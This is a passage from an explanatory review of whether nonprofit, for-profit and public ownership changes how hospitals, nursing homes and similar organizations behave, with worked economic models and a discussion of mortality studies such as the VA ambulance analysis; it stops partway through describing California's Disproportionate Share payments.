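# Does legal form predict behavior? Nonprofit, for-profit and public ownership in hospitals, nursing homes, education, research and AI companies

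## Nonprofit, for-profit and public owners: what the law fixes and why conduct might differ

Legal form is the kind of organization that the law recognizes, such as a nonprofit, a for-profit company or a government body. In most industries one form dominates; investors own nearly all car makers, for example. But hospitals, nursing homes, schools, universities and research institutes of several forms do much the same work, often in the same town and for the same payers. For decades, economists have used this overlap to study whether legal form changes what an organization does. Form might affect how well an organization treats people, how it responds to financial incentives, how much risk it takes, and its mission adherence, meaning how far it keeps to its stated purpose when doing so costs money. The question now also applies to AI companies, some of which have chosen unusual forms to protect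 a public mission.

Scholars disagree about whether legal form predicts behavior, partly because the law fixes so little. It determines who may take the surplus, who picks the board and who can go to court over the board's conduct. It leaves staffing, prices and the treatment of patients or pupils largely to managers, within rules that mostly apply to every form. Many scholars expect people who cannot keep the profit to have less reason to skimp. Others reply that managers without shareholders are not accountable to anyone in particular and may run the organization for their own comfort. Form may also hardly matter, since all the hospitals in a city hire from the same pool of nurses and face the same inspectors. Comparing averages cannot settle the question, because organizations of different forms often serve different people, a problem researchers call selection.

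Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where two public insurance programs pay for a large share of care. Medicare, a federal program, covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together, covers people with low incomes.

### What the law fixes

The legal forms differ in who may receive the surplus (the revenue left after costs), who appoints the directors, and who can go to court if the directors breach their duties to the organization's purpose or its owners. An injured patient, by contrast, can generally sue a hospital whoever owns it.

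Shareholders in a **for-profit company** have all three powers. They receive the surplus through dividends or a higher share price, elect the directors, and can sue directors on the company's behalf. Hwang and Lund (2025) point out in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that shareholders also have a reason to use these powers, because an overpaid executive leaves less money for dividends.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn a surplus, and many do, but the law bars it from paying that surplus to the people who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. Managers may receive salaries, benefits and limited kinds of performance pay, but any surplus must go back into the organization's work. The board commonly chooses its own successors, though in some nonprofits the members vote. Directors owe legal duties to the organization, but few people have both the right and the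 incentive to enforce them. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, whose offices, according to Hwang and Lund, generally lack the resources and incentives to watch closely. An organization can be a nonprofit under state law without being tax-exempt, and some American nonprofits are older than the federal income tax.

A **public provider** is an organization that a government owns or directly runs, such as a county hospital or a state university. Any surplus ultimately belongs to the government, which may take it or leave it with the provider. Elected officials usually appoint the board or the manager, though in some places voters elect the board. Citizens have only a limited right to sue over how officials run the provider, and control works mostly through elections, budgets and audits.

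The **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have an added duty. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. On the three questions, though, a PBC looks much like any other company. Shareholders receive the surplus and elect the directors. Only shareholders, not the intended beneficiaries, can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Directors of a PBC may therefore give up some profit for the mission, but investors still choose the directors unless the company makes another arrangement, as the AI developer Anthropic did with a trust.

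Control rights (the powers to appoint directors, veto decisions or stop a project) can be separate from the right to profits, so an organization's legal form is not always a guide to who holds power in it. The Danish brewer Carlsberg is a for-profit company, but a nonprofit foundation holds the controlling interest and spends its dividends on research. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that about 1,400 such foundations in Denmark account for 5 to 10 percent of economic activity and more than 70 percent of the stock market's value.

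### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* gives the most influential legal account of why nonprofits exist. Someone who arrives at a hospital in an emergency cannot shop around, and a parent who pays for college has trouble judging what Hansmann called a "complex and subtle service". A seller who can keep the profit has an incentive to exploit such buyers. Hansmann called this contract failure. Buyers know that an ordinary contract will not protect them, so they look for a seller with less to gain from cheating. The non-distribution constraint makes the nonprofit such a seller.

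The theory rests on hard-to-check quality, meaning quality that a buyer cannot verify or write into a contract (economists say "non-contractible"). Sometimes the buyer never learns what happened, as when a nursing home keeps a resident quiet with sedatives because they cost less than staff. When a school replaces good teachers with cheap ones, the buyer may know but be unable to prove to a judge that the school broke a promise. In both cases the theory predicts that nonprofits will deliver more of this quality. It gives no reason to expect a difference in things buyers can check, such as the size of a room.

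Hansmann's critics have mostly questioned how widely his theory of contract failure applies. Ellman (1982) argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that it fits donors much better than customers. A donor pays for something that goes to a stranger and has little way of knowing whether it arrived, whereas nonprofits that serve their own customers solve a different problem. Hwang and Lund object that nonprofits also control breweries, candy makers and furniture companies, whose products any buyer can judge, and that rankings and advisers now describe colleges in detail. Their examples show that a nonprofit owner can prosper without contract failure, but they are weaker evidence about hospitals and nursing homes, where patients' ignorance about their care may matter a good deal.

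### What a cut in quality is worth to the manager

Hansmann left the manager's reasoning informal. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, wrote it down as a small model, and much of the later literature starts from it. A founder sells a service, collects the price in advance and only then decides how good the service will be. The founder's payoff is

U = I + d × Z − b × (Q − q)

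Here I is cash income and Z is perks, such as better offices, shorter days, free meals and more generous benefits. A dollar of perks is worth d to the manager, where d is below 1 because most people would rather have the dollar. Q is full quality, q is the quality the manager actually delivers, and b is how much each unit of shortfall hurts the manager, through conscience or reputation. The manager of a for-profit firm receives the surplus as I, while the manager of a nonprofit can receive it only as Z.

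Suppose a cut in quality saves 100, and the manager counts the guilt and damage to their reputation as a loss of 60. An owner-manager who keeps the whole 100 comes out 40 ahead and makes the cut. A nonprofit manager can enjoy the 100 only as perks. If perks are worth half their price to the manager, the gain is 50, which is less than the loss of 60, so the manager leaves quality alone. The two managers can have the same scruples and still choose differently because the savings are worth less to the nonprofit manager.

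A manager cuts quality when d × saving exceeds the personal cost. With d at one half and a saving of 100, both managers cut if the personal cost is below 50, only the for-profit manager cuts if it is between 50 and 100, and neither cuts if it is above 100. The nonprofit form protects quality less when the saving is larger. If the same cut saved 130, the nonprofit manager would gain 65 in perks and go ahead. When quality can vary continuously, the owner of a for-profit firm lowers it until the last unit cut saves exactly b. Each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before, so the nonprofit manager, who stops when the last unit cut saves b/d, stops at a higher quality.

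A selfish founder may accept such a restriction because buyers foresee that a for-profit owner will cut quality, and they pay less. Say that buyers value the lost quality at 200 and that the business would clear 300 at full quality. A for-profit owner receives 200 less, saves 100 by cutting quality and suffers 60 from doing so, which leaves 140. A nonprofit founder receives the full price and takes the 300 as perks, which are worth 150 to him, so he narrowly prefers nonprofit status. If the business would clear 400, the for-profit form gives him 240 and the nonprofit form 200, so he prefers a for-profit firm. Glaeser and Shleifer likewise conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

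In the model, a general gift to a nonprofit also lowers d, because a manager who already has plenty of perks values additional ones less. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the cut that saved 130 gives the manager perks worth only 52, which is no longer enough to justify making it. A gift to a for-profit owner has no such effect, because the owner still values each extra dollar saved at a full dollar. The model therefore implies that donations raise quality in nonprofits, and that rich nonprofits should pursue extra revenue less eagerly than poor ones.

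Nonprofit status works as a commitment only if the founder can't charge a trusted nonprofit's price and then turn it into a for-profit company. Glaeser and Shleifer considered the commitment fairly credible because American law limits what can happen to the money after such a conversion, though they acknowledged some abuses. Reputation can also weaken the case for nonprofit status, since a firm that wants repeat customers has its own reason not to cheat. Ghatak and Mueller (2010) cite work by Vlassopoulos (2009) in which for-profit status may be the better choice once the model includes reputation.

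*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects the practice of comparing one manager's benefit from cheating with the other's. That comparison can mislead because the managers' personal costs may also differ. The worked example assumed that both face a personal cost of 60. If the nonprofit manager's cost were only 40, perhaps because no shareholder or attorney general is watching, a gain of 50 would be enough and the nonprofit would cut as well. A smaller gain from cheating therefore protects buyers only if the personal cost is not smaller too, which has to be established by evidence because the model simply assumes the costs.

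The theory is hard to test because researchers often cannot measure the quality that buyers cannot verify. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this as one reason some hospital comparisons found no difference between the forms. The explanation is reasonable, but it could be used to defend the theory against almost any null result. It is strongest when a study measures something hospitals know their payers track, and much weaker when the study measures patient deaths.

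### Private contractors and public managers

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, compared a government that runs a service itself with one that hires a private contractor. Their main case is prisons. No contract can list everything that may come up in a prison, and on their account the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. A private contractor who owns the prison can therefore change how it runs without asking anyone, while a public warden needs the government's consent.

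Suppose a private contractor running a prison could, with effort worth 50 to him, find a way to use fewer guards. The change saves 100 but does 70 of damage to safety without breaching the contract. He keeps the 100, so he makes the effort and ends up 50 ahead. The government bears the damage, and the two sides together are 20 worse off. A public warden with the same opportunity would have to bargain with the government over the net gain of 30. Half of that is 15, which is less than the 50 of effort, so he would not pursue the change and the prison would keep its guards.

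Improvements work the other way. Suppose a better way of running the prison is worth 40 after its costs and takes effort worth 15. The contractor has to persuade the government to pay for it, but an even split of the 40 gives him 20, so he goes ahead. The government can replace a warden it employs, however, and keep part of the value of his idea. If half the value survives his departure, he can bargain over only 20. His share is then 10, which is less than his effort is worth, so he doesn't make the improvement.

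In symbols, let c be the saving and h the harm from effort on cutting costs, and let g be the net gain from effort on improving quality. Let λ be the part of an idea's value that disappears if the manager leaves. A prime marks the effect of one more unit of effort, which costs 1. Then effort stops where:

- for society's benefit, c′ − h′ = 1 and g′ = 1
- under a private contractor, c′ = 1 and g′/2 = 1
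- under a public manager, λ(c′ − h′)/2 = 1 and λg′/2 = 1

The whole case against contracting out is that the contractor's condition omits the harm h′. The case against public provision is the λ/2 in both of the manager's conditions. It follows that costs are always lower under the private contractor, while quality can be higher or lower, depending on whether the damage from cost cutting outweighs the contractor's stronger incentive to improve quality. Hart and colleagues therefore favor public provision only where cost cutting does serious harm and either improvement matters little or public managers have nearly as strong a reason to improve quality as a contractor has.

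The model has limits that matter for later comparisons. It assumes that a cost cut never does more harm than it saves. Hart and colleagues call this an important assumption, since a prison that skips training its guards might cause damage well beyond the money saved. The model also leaves out competition between suppliers. Where buyers can judge quality and move elsewhere, a private owner has to accept a lower price for any shortfall in quality, and the case for public provision weakens or disappears. The model also assumes that the government serves the public. Corrupt politicians will privatize too much, because they can get larger bribes for a contract than for a warden's job, while politicians who use public jobs to win votes will privatize too little. Nor does the model cover nonprofit contractors. A nonprofit would control the prison like any other private owner but could not pocket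 the savings, so one would expect its conduct to fall somewhere between that of a for-profit contractor and a public prison.

### People who choose their employer

The explanations so far would hold even if all managers were the same kind of person. The economist Burton Weisbrod suggested that people who care more about service than about income gravitate to nonprofits, which he called managerial sorting. Duggan, who tested this theory and two others on California hospitals in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, reasoned that altruistic managers may pursue well-paid patients as keenly as anyone, because their hospitals need the money too. But managers who care about poor patients should spend more of an unrestricted windfall on them than other managers would.

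Sorting also follows from the Glaeser–Shleifer model under certain conditions, since a founder with a high b gives up less by promising not to cut quality. If sorting fully explains the differences in conduct, legal form indicates what kind of person chose it but does little by itself. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have convinced everyone of her commitment to the poor while running a for-profit firm. If conduct depends on what managers may keep, it should shift soon after a conversion (a change from one legal form to another), but if it depends on who works at the organization, it should shift as people leave, which may take years.

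Hwang and Lund have recently built a broader theory on similar ground. They ask why many nonprofits thrive without shareholders to keep managers from serving themselves. They argue that a sincere purpose partly substitutes for shareholder monitoring, because it gives managers direction, motivates staff, and leads employees and customers to object when the organization strays. People believe in a purpose when the organization visibly gives up profit for it, which gives nonprofits an advantage over companies that merely announce one. The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on successful examples, and nonprofits whose purpose failed to keep managers in check are easier to overlook.

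### Who covers the losses

The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint while studying state firms in socialist economies. A firm's budget constraint is hard if it must cover its costs from its own earnings, and soft if its managers know that somebody else, usually the state, will make up the shortfall. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) revisited the idea after economists had applied it well beyond socialist economies.

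Most of that literature concerns rescues, but for hospitals it matters as much that an owner who covers losses can also take back gains. If a county hospital earns an extra 100 by attracting patients whose care is better reimbursed, and the county then cuts its subsidy by 100, the hospital gains nothing. Its managers will soon stop responding to such opportunities, whether they are public-spirited or selfish. A private hospital keeps the 100 whether it is for-profit or nonprofit, so this theory predicts a difference between public and private owners. The two theories based on the non-distribution constraint instead predict a difference between for-profit owners and all others.

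A soft budget does not strictly depend on legal form, however. A private company also has one if its parent covers its losses or the government would never let it fail, and a government can tell its hospital to stay within its budget.

### What the theories predict

None of the five theories was developed to explain risk-taking, so their predictions about it are inferences. Contract failure and the contractor model extend to risk most easily. Whoever keeps the savings from a staffing cut and escapes the harm will favor the cut, whether the harm is a certain loss of quality or a small chance of disaster. The Glaeser–Shleifer model adds a reason for nonprofit managers to be cautious, because they take the surplus as perks and each additional perk is worth less to them. Suppose a manager values the perks from a surplus of 100 at 50 and those from a surplus of 200 at only 80. An even bet between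 no surplus and a surplus of 200 is then worth 40 on average, so the manager prefers a certain surplus of 100. An owner who values cash at face value would be indifferent. A soft budget can either encourage or discourage risk-taking, since managers who expect a rescue worry less about losses, while those who expect the owner to claim any gain have less reason to pursue one.

| Theory | Quality | Response to money | Risk |
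|---|---|---|---|
| Contract failure | Nonprofits better where buyers cannot judge; no gap where they can | Nonprofits less ready to profit from buyers' ignorance | Nonprofits less ready to take risks that buyers cannot see |
| Weaker rewards for cutting quality | Nonprofits better on hard-to-check quality, unless the saving is very large | Nonprofits respond, but less than for-profits; rich nonprofits least | Nonprofits more cautious |
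| Contractors who control the service | Private owners worse where cheap methods do much harm, better where improvement matters most | Private owners always cut costs further than public ones | Private contractors take more risks with whatever the contract leaves out |
| Sorting by motive | Nonprofit and public providers better, for as long as the same people stay | Similar pursuit of well-paid work; nonprofit and public providers spend more of a windfall on people in need | Depends on the people; no clear prediction |
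| Soft budget constraint | No direct prediction; extra revenue may never reach the service | Public providers respond least; for-profits and nonprofits respond alike | Public managers fear losses less and gain less from success |

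## Patient deaths in hospitals, and why studies of ownership disagree

Most studies of hospital ownership and quality count deaths. Records of deaths are fairly reliable, and patients can rarely judge beforehand which hospital is more likely to save them. If nonprofits protect the quality that patients cannot see, their patients should die less often. But even if care is equally good, death rates can differ because some hospitals admit sicker patients.

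Suppose a for-profit and a nonprofit hospital give identical care. At both, 2 percent of mildly ill patients and 10 percent of severely ill patients die. If 80 percent of the for-profit's patients are mildly ill, 3.6 percent of all its patients die. If only half of the nonprofit's patients are mildly ill, 6 percent die. The for-profit looks much safer, but a patient with a given illness would be no more likely to survive there.

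The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which means comparing patients of similar age and with similar illnesses. With accurate records it would work perfectly here, since the two hospitals do equally well with mild cases and equally well with severe ones. But researchers depend on hospitals' own records, which can mislead. Suppose the for-profit earns more for complicated cases and records 20 of every 100 patients as severe when they are mild. Its "severe" group now holds 40 patients, half of whom face only a 2 percent risk of death, so 6 percent of the group die. The nonprofit still loses 10 percent of its severe cases, so the adjusted comparison would make the for-profit look better at treating them.

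Dialysis centers, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, are a real example. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compared about 366,000 patients at for-profit centers with 34,000 at nonprofit ones. After adjustment for age, race, sex and time on dialysis, the nonprofits' patients were hospitalized 4 percent less often. The difference disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for region, how long the owner had held the center, and whether a kidney specialist had treated the patient before dialysis began, which the center doesn't control. The extra adjustment excluded about 123,000 patients whose records lacked the information, so part of the change may reflect who remained in the sample.

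### Pooling the American studies

In a 2002 meta-analysis, Devereaux and colleagues combined the results of many studies of hospital deaths into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Canada was then debating whether to allow more for-profit care, but all the studies came from the United States, and most covered Medicare patients. Across 14 sets of results on adults, the relative risk of death at for-profit hospitals compared with private nonprofits was 1.020 (95 percent confidence interval 1.003 to 1.038). If 60 of every 1,000 patients die at a nonprofit, about 61 would die at a for-profit. In a separate analysis of eight studies of dialysis centers, the relative risk was 1.08 (1.04 to 1.13).

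One extra death per thousand patients amounts to thousands of deaths over millions of hospital stays, but a small difference in patient mix can produce a gap that size. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical care, if 50 percent of the nonprofit's patients and 51.5 percent of the for-profit's are severe cases, the death rates are 6 and 6.12 percent, a relative risk of 1.02.

Devereaux and colleagues replied that in studies giving results both before and after adjusting for illness, the adjustment moved the results in the nonprofits' favor, which suggests that nonprofits treated sicker patients. Any illness missing from the records would then make nonprofits look worse than they are. The argument is fair, but it assumes that unrecorded illness follows the same pattern as recorded illness. They also had some evidence that staffing was a cause. In two of the studies, the for-profits'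 excess risk shrank from 6 to 4 percent and from 3 to 1 percent when researchers compared hospitals with similar numbers of skilled staff. Thin staffing saves money and is hard for patients to detect, so this fits the theory that owners who keep the savings cut quality further.

The economist Brian Ferguson (2002) criticized the meta-analysis in *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality*, a paper for a Canadian Senate committee. He noted that press reports cited 38 million patient records, but only two of the studies had analyzed individual patients. The others compared average death rates across a few thousand hospitals. For half of the studies, Devereaux and colleagues had to approximate how many patients each type of hospital treated. The studies also controlled for different factors. A study that omits an important factor gives a biased estimate, and pooling carries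 that bias into the combined result.

Ferguson also pointed out that some of the researchers whose results were pooled had drawn milder conclusions. Sloan and colleagues found no support for the claim that for-profits cut costs at the expense of quality. McClellan and Staiger did find slightly better results at nonprofits for elderly heart patients, but the variation within each type of hospital was enormous. They suggested that for-profits may enter markets where care was already poor. If so, this selection of hospitals, rather than patients, would make for-profits compare badly with nonprofits nationwide even if they matched or improved on the hospitals in their own towns.

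Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, examined why studies disagreed, using 31 American studies of patient outcomes that excluded Veterans Affairs hospitals. Of the 25 comparisons of deaths at for-profit and nonprofit hospitals, 22 showed no significant difference. Two favored nonprofits and one favored for-profits, according to Anderson, Wimmer and colleagues (2025) in *The relationship between healthcare provider ownership and performance in high-income countries*. Government hospitals had significantly higher mortality than nonprofits in 5 of 12 comparisons, and the other 7 showed no significant difference.

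These counts conflict less with a relative risk of 1.02 than they seem to. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 6 and 6.12 percent, a single study would need roughly 600,000 patients at each type of hospital, and more in practice, because patients in the same hospital share its doctors and nurses. Studies would therefore produce mostly insignificant results whether the true effect was that small or zero.

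Eggleston and colleagues then treated each published estimate as a data point and examined which study features were associated with which results. The table shows the main patterns. "Worse" means more deaths or other harm than at private nonprofit hospitals.

| What the researchers did | For-profit hospitals | Government hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzed individual patients | No difference | No difference |
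| Analyzed hospital averages | Worse, but not significantly | Clearly worse |
| Ignored patients' other illnesses | Worse | Worse |
| Adjusted for patients' other illnesses | No difference | Worse, by a wider margin |
| Counted deaths from all causes | No difference | Worse |
| Counted deaths from heart conditions | Worse | Worse, by a smaller margin |
| Used data spanning the 1980s and 1990s | Worse | Worse |
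| Used data from the 1990s onward only | Almost no difference | Worse, by a similar margin |

Eggleston and colleagues warned against relying on the studies that adjusted for patients' other illnesses to conclude that for-profit hospitals are no more dangerous. Those studies also tended to have older data and to follow patients only until they left the hospital, and there were too few studies to test all these features at once. The gap shrank in later data, perhaps because competition made the two types of hospital more alike or because later researchers had better ways of dealing with selection.

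They had two further objections to pooling. Devereaux and colleagues described their studies as covering more than 26,000 hospitals, but the United States has fewer than 6,000. Many of the studies used the same Medicare records for the same years, so the meta-analysis counted some hospitals several times. It also measured precision by the number of patients, although all patients in a hospital share its ownership type. A study of 100,000 patients in 20 hospitals has closer to 20 observations of ownership than 100,000. Correcting for either problem would widen the confidence interval, and the published interval only just excluded a relative risk of 1.

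The 2008 published version of *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, like the 2006 working paper, found that pooled estimates depend on which studies are included and how much they overlap. It also found that results depend on region, which had explained little about patient outcomes in the working paper. Eggleston and colleagues thought the effect of ownership was more likely to vary by market and period than to have a single true value. The differences they found were small. Most standardized correlations between ownership and outcomes were under 0.1, so ownership would account for less than 1 percent of the variation left after other factors. Hospitals of the same form differed from each other at least as much as hospitals of different forms did.

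Later studies have also had mixed results. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* followed new patients from 1998 to 2003 and found similar death rates at both types of center, whereas the earlier pooled figure showed 8 percent excess mortality at for-profits. The for-profits' patients did better on some clinical measures, such as how thoroughly dialysis cleaned the blood, but fewer of them were on the waiting list for a transplant. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a recent study of American heart attack patients, found that 6.26 percent of patients at for-profit hospitals died during their stay, compared with 6.53 percent at nonprofits, but the for-profits' patients were more likely to need unplanned readmission within 30 days. These death rates exclude patients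 who died after going home, so the lower figure may not mean that more patients survived.

### What twenty reviews agree on

By 2025 there were enough systematic reviews of ownership and performance for Anderson and colleagues to review them together. They covered hospitals, nursing homes and other care in high-income countries, and excluded ten reviews of poor quality. The remaining 20 drew on 474 separate studies, mostly American, with little overlap between reviews.

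Anderson and colleagues found no consistent relationship between hospital ownership and deaths or other health outcomes. Results were also mixed in a review of European studies, where three of the seven studies of health outcomes favored private hospitals and four favored public ones. Public hospitals did better in France, for example, and private ones in Germany.

Other results were more consistent. Private hospitals tended to serve wealthier patients and to take simpler, cheaper cases. In Europe, eight of eleven studies found that people from poorer backgrounds had less access to private hospitals, and the other three found for-profits selecting easier cases. American for-profits also charged more, with payments for care 19 percent higher than at private nonprofits in a pooled analysis of eight studies. All five American studies of patient satisfaction found it lower at for-profits. Staffing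 levels and job satisfaction were generally lower under for-profit owners, though much of that evidence comes from nursing homes and from hospitals that changed owners.

Anderson and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their hospital evidence supports. They report more consistent evidence that for-profit care harms patient outcomes, access and staff, but for outcomes this rests mainly on nursing homes, since they describe the hospital results as inconsistent. They also count how many studies point each way, which gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Many of the studies group nonprofit and for-profit hospitals together as "private", and few separate the effect of ownership from that of how each hospital earns its money.

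In British studies, the results can depend heavily on the strength of the design. Britain's National Health Service runs its own hospitals and also pays private ones to treat some of its patients. Of 12 British studies of health outcomes, 9 found better outcomes in private hospitals, 1 found better outcomes in public hospitals and 2 found no difference. The two that found no difference used instrumental variables to account for differences in illness that the records did not capture. Most studies also found shorter stays in private hospitals, but when researchers used an instrumental variable, private stays were longer. If private hospitals take healthier patients, as the evidence on patient mix suggests, an ordinary comparison will make them look better than they are.

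### Comparing patients who did not choose their hospital

An instrumental variable affects which hospital a patient uses, and affects the patient's health only through that choice. Distance is a common example. Suppose 60 percent of patients who live near a private hospital use it, compared with 20 percent of those who live farther away. Researchers compare death rates for everyone in the two groups, whichever hospital each person used. If the near group's death rate is 0.8 percentage points lower, the difference must come from the extra 40 percent of people who used the private hospital because it was close. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives an average reduction of 2 percentage points for those people.

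Sicker patients may still prefer one hospital to the other, but this doesn't bias the comparison, because the method groups patients by where they live. It does require the two groups to be equally healthy to begin with. If private hospitals open in rich suburbs, people who live near one will be healthier for reasons unrelated to the hospital, and the estimate will be wrong. The result also applies only to people whose choice of hospital depends on distance, so it may not hold for those who would cross the country for a particular surgeon.

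*Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2023) uses ambulance assignment in emergencies as a better instrument. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own hospitals and employs its own doctors, and about 9 million veterans are enrolled. Veterans aged 65 and over usually have Medicare too, so they can choose a VA or a private hospital. Those who choose the VA tend to be sicker, so a simple comparison is misleading. But a veteran who collapses at home and calls 911 may end up at either hospital, depending on which ambulance comes.

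The design works as follows.

1. Several ambulance companies serve the same area. Which one answers a call depends on things like rotation schedules and which vehicle is free nearby, and these have little to do with how ill the caller is.
2. The companies have different habits. Because of who owns them or where they have their base, some take veterans to VA hospitals more often than others do.
3. For each ride, the researchers calculated what share of the company's other veteran patients went to a VA hospital. They left out the patient in question, so that the patient's own condition could not affect the figure.
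4. They compared veterans in the same zip code who had similar ambulance service, the same kind of pickup place, similar dates and similar past use of VA and other care, but who got companies with different habits.

The sample covered 401,319 emergency ambulance rides between 2001 and 2014 by patients who had used VA care in the previous year and lived within 20 miles of both a VA and a non-VA hospital. If one ambulance company takes 30 percent of its veterans to the VA and another takes 50 percent, Chan and colleagues' figures imply that a patient who gets the second company is 17.6 percentage points more likely to arrive at a VA hospital and 0.8 points less likely to die within 28 days. Dividing 0.8 by 0.176 gives a reduction in 28-day mortality of about 4.5 points for patients who went to the VA because of which company picked them up.

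This removes selection only if the ambulance companies that take patients to VA hospitals more often do not also pick up healthier people. Chan and colleagues checked this by leaving factors that predict death, including age and 31 types of illness, out of their controls and comparing them across companies. Patients of companies that used VA hospitals more or less often had the same predicted risk of death, but different actual death rates. The estimate barely moved when the researchers added these factors as controls.

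Companies that favor the VA might also have better crews, which could explain the result. To test this, Chan and colleagues looked at veterans who rode with the same companies but had not used the VA before and almost never went there. If better crews were the explanation, these veterans should also have survived more often with the companies that favor the VA. Accounting for their death rates left the estimate essentially unchanged.

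The headline figure of 46 percent comes from dividing the 4.5-point reduction by the sample's average 28-day death rate of 9.7 percent. It slightly overstates the VA's advantage. Among patients whose destination depended on the ambulance company, those who went to private hospitals died more often than the sample average, so the proportional reduction for this group was smaller. The evidence that VA hospitals saved lives is strong, but the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.0 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from modest to very large.

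An ordinary comparison of the same patients, with adjustments, gave the VA an advantage of only 2.4 points. The systematic review *Veterans Health Administration (VA) vs. Non-VA Healthcare Quality* describes a larger set of about 1.5 million ambulance rides with much the same gap, 9.32 deaths per 100 patients within 30 days at VA hospitals and 11.67 elsewhere. At 28 days, the difference between the ordinary estimate and the ambulance estimate could be due to chance. The effect of selection became clearer over the following year. In the ordinary comparison, the VA's advantage had disappeared after nine or ten months, and its patients then died more often than the others, as expected of a sicker group. Among patients whose hospital depended on the ambulance company, the VA's advantage appeared in the first week and persisted.

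About 18 percent of the patients fell into that group. Whichever company took them, 24 percent would still have gone to the VA and 58 percent would still have gone elsewhere. The estimate strictly applies only to the 18 percent, who were more likely than the rest to be Black, to have low incomes and to have visited a VA emergency department before. Chan and colleagues found no type of veteran for whom the VA was worse, and they found larger benefits for the sickest.

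### Public ownership or a better-organized system

VA care also cost taxpayers and patients $2,598 (21 percent) less over the 28 days, mostly because the VA's patients spent fewer days in the hospital. In Hart and colleagues' prison model, the private contractor always has lower costs, but it receives a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves. Medicare pays private hospitals more when they admit more patients and do more for them, so they have less reason to economize. The VA's budget depends mainly on the needs of its enrolled veterans.

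The services that hospitals recorded fit this account. The odds of recording a consultation as complex rather than simple were more than five times higher in the private hospitals. VA staff recorded telephone calls to patients, for which Medicare pays little, while private hospitals recorded none. Some of this reflects billing rather than treatment, as with the hospital that labels mild cases severe. But calls after discharge may well help patients, and a hospital that earns almost nothing from them has little reason to make them.

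Government ownership alone doesn't seem to explain the VA's lower death rate. In the American studies that Eggleston and colleagues collected, county and state hospitals did no better than private nonprofits and sometimes did worse. Those hospitals often treat poor patients with many health problems, which may make their results look worse. But they also lack most of what makes the VA unusual, including its own network of clinics and a single record for each patient.

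Chan and colleagues could test one explanation for the VA's advantage, shared records, though only indirectly. The VA introduced electronic records in the mid-1990s. As late as 2009, only 1.5 percent of American hospitals outside the federal government had them in all departments. An emergency doctor at the VA could look up an unconscious patient's drugs and past illnesses when most other doctors could not. The researchers used the same ambulance method to test whether veterans who used only private hospitals did better when taken to their usual one. Before 2009, going to the usual hospital made almost no difference. After a federal law that year pushed hospitals to adopt electronic records, it lowered the death rate by about 1.9 percentage points, a little under half of the VA's advantage.

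That suggests records matter most when the patient is already known to the hospital, which also fits the larger benefit for veterans who had used the VA more. The evidence is only suggestive, because other changes in private hospitals after 2009 could have had a similar effect. This test leaves more than half of the VA's advantage unexplained. The VA hospitals were also more often teaching hospitals, but the advantage varied little with that or any other hospital trait the researchers examined.

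Salaries may account for some of the rest. VA doctors receive a salary, whereas most other American doctors work independently of the hospitals where they treat patients. Chan and co-authors wrote in a companion article that a salary "avoids incentives to over-treat or under-treat", as quoted by the Association of Health Care Journalists in *Study suggests veterans are more likely to survive after receiving emergency care* (2022). They did not test this separately, which would have been hard because all VA doctors are on salary. A government can pay its hospitals for each service they perform, and a private nonprofit can adopt both salaries and shared records. But public ownership may have made it easier for the VA to introduce these practices together, in one organization that expects to look after the same people for decades.

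Other comparisons between government-run and private hospitals only partly agree. *Mortality Among US Veterans Admitted to Community vs Veterans Health Administration Hospitals* (Ohl, Richardson Miell and colleagues, 2023) covers 64,856 older veterans and reports higher 30-day mortality from COVID-19 at hospitals outside the VA. It relies on risk adjustment, so unrecorded differences between the patients could have affected the result. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz studied mothers in military families who moved between two births and so had them in different hospitals. The private hospitals cost more, but the mothers had fewer complications there. Chan and colleagues cite this study as perhaps the only other strong test of public against private care. Hospitals usually have months of notice before a birth and know the mother's history, while an ambulance patient may arrive unable to speak, so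 a shared record could well help more in an emergency than in a maternity ward.

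## How hospitals of each kind respond to money

When a government changes what it pays every hospital, researchers can compare how for-profit, nonprofit and public hospitals respond. These comparisons can reveal more about motives than death rates do. Duggan used such a change in California to test three explanations for differences in behavior: the non-distribution constraint, managers' altruism and the soft budget constraint.

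### California's payments for treating the poor

In 1990 Medicaid paid California hospitals about 80 percent of the cost of treating its patients, and uninsured patients usually paid less. Many hospitals covered the loss with profits from well-insured patients, but hospitals that treated mainly poor people had few such patients. After Congress encouraged states to help these hospitals, California created its Disproportionate Share program (DSH) in late 1990. Counties that owned hospitals for the poor paid into a fund, and the federal government matched every dollar.

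The state calculated a "low-income number" for each hospital, the percentage of its costs that came from Medicaid and uninsured patients. Only hospitals at 25 percent or more received extra money, which the state paid for each day that a Medicaid patient spent there in the following year. The rate started at $240 a day and rose with the low-income number to $1,052.

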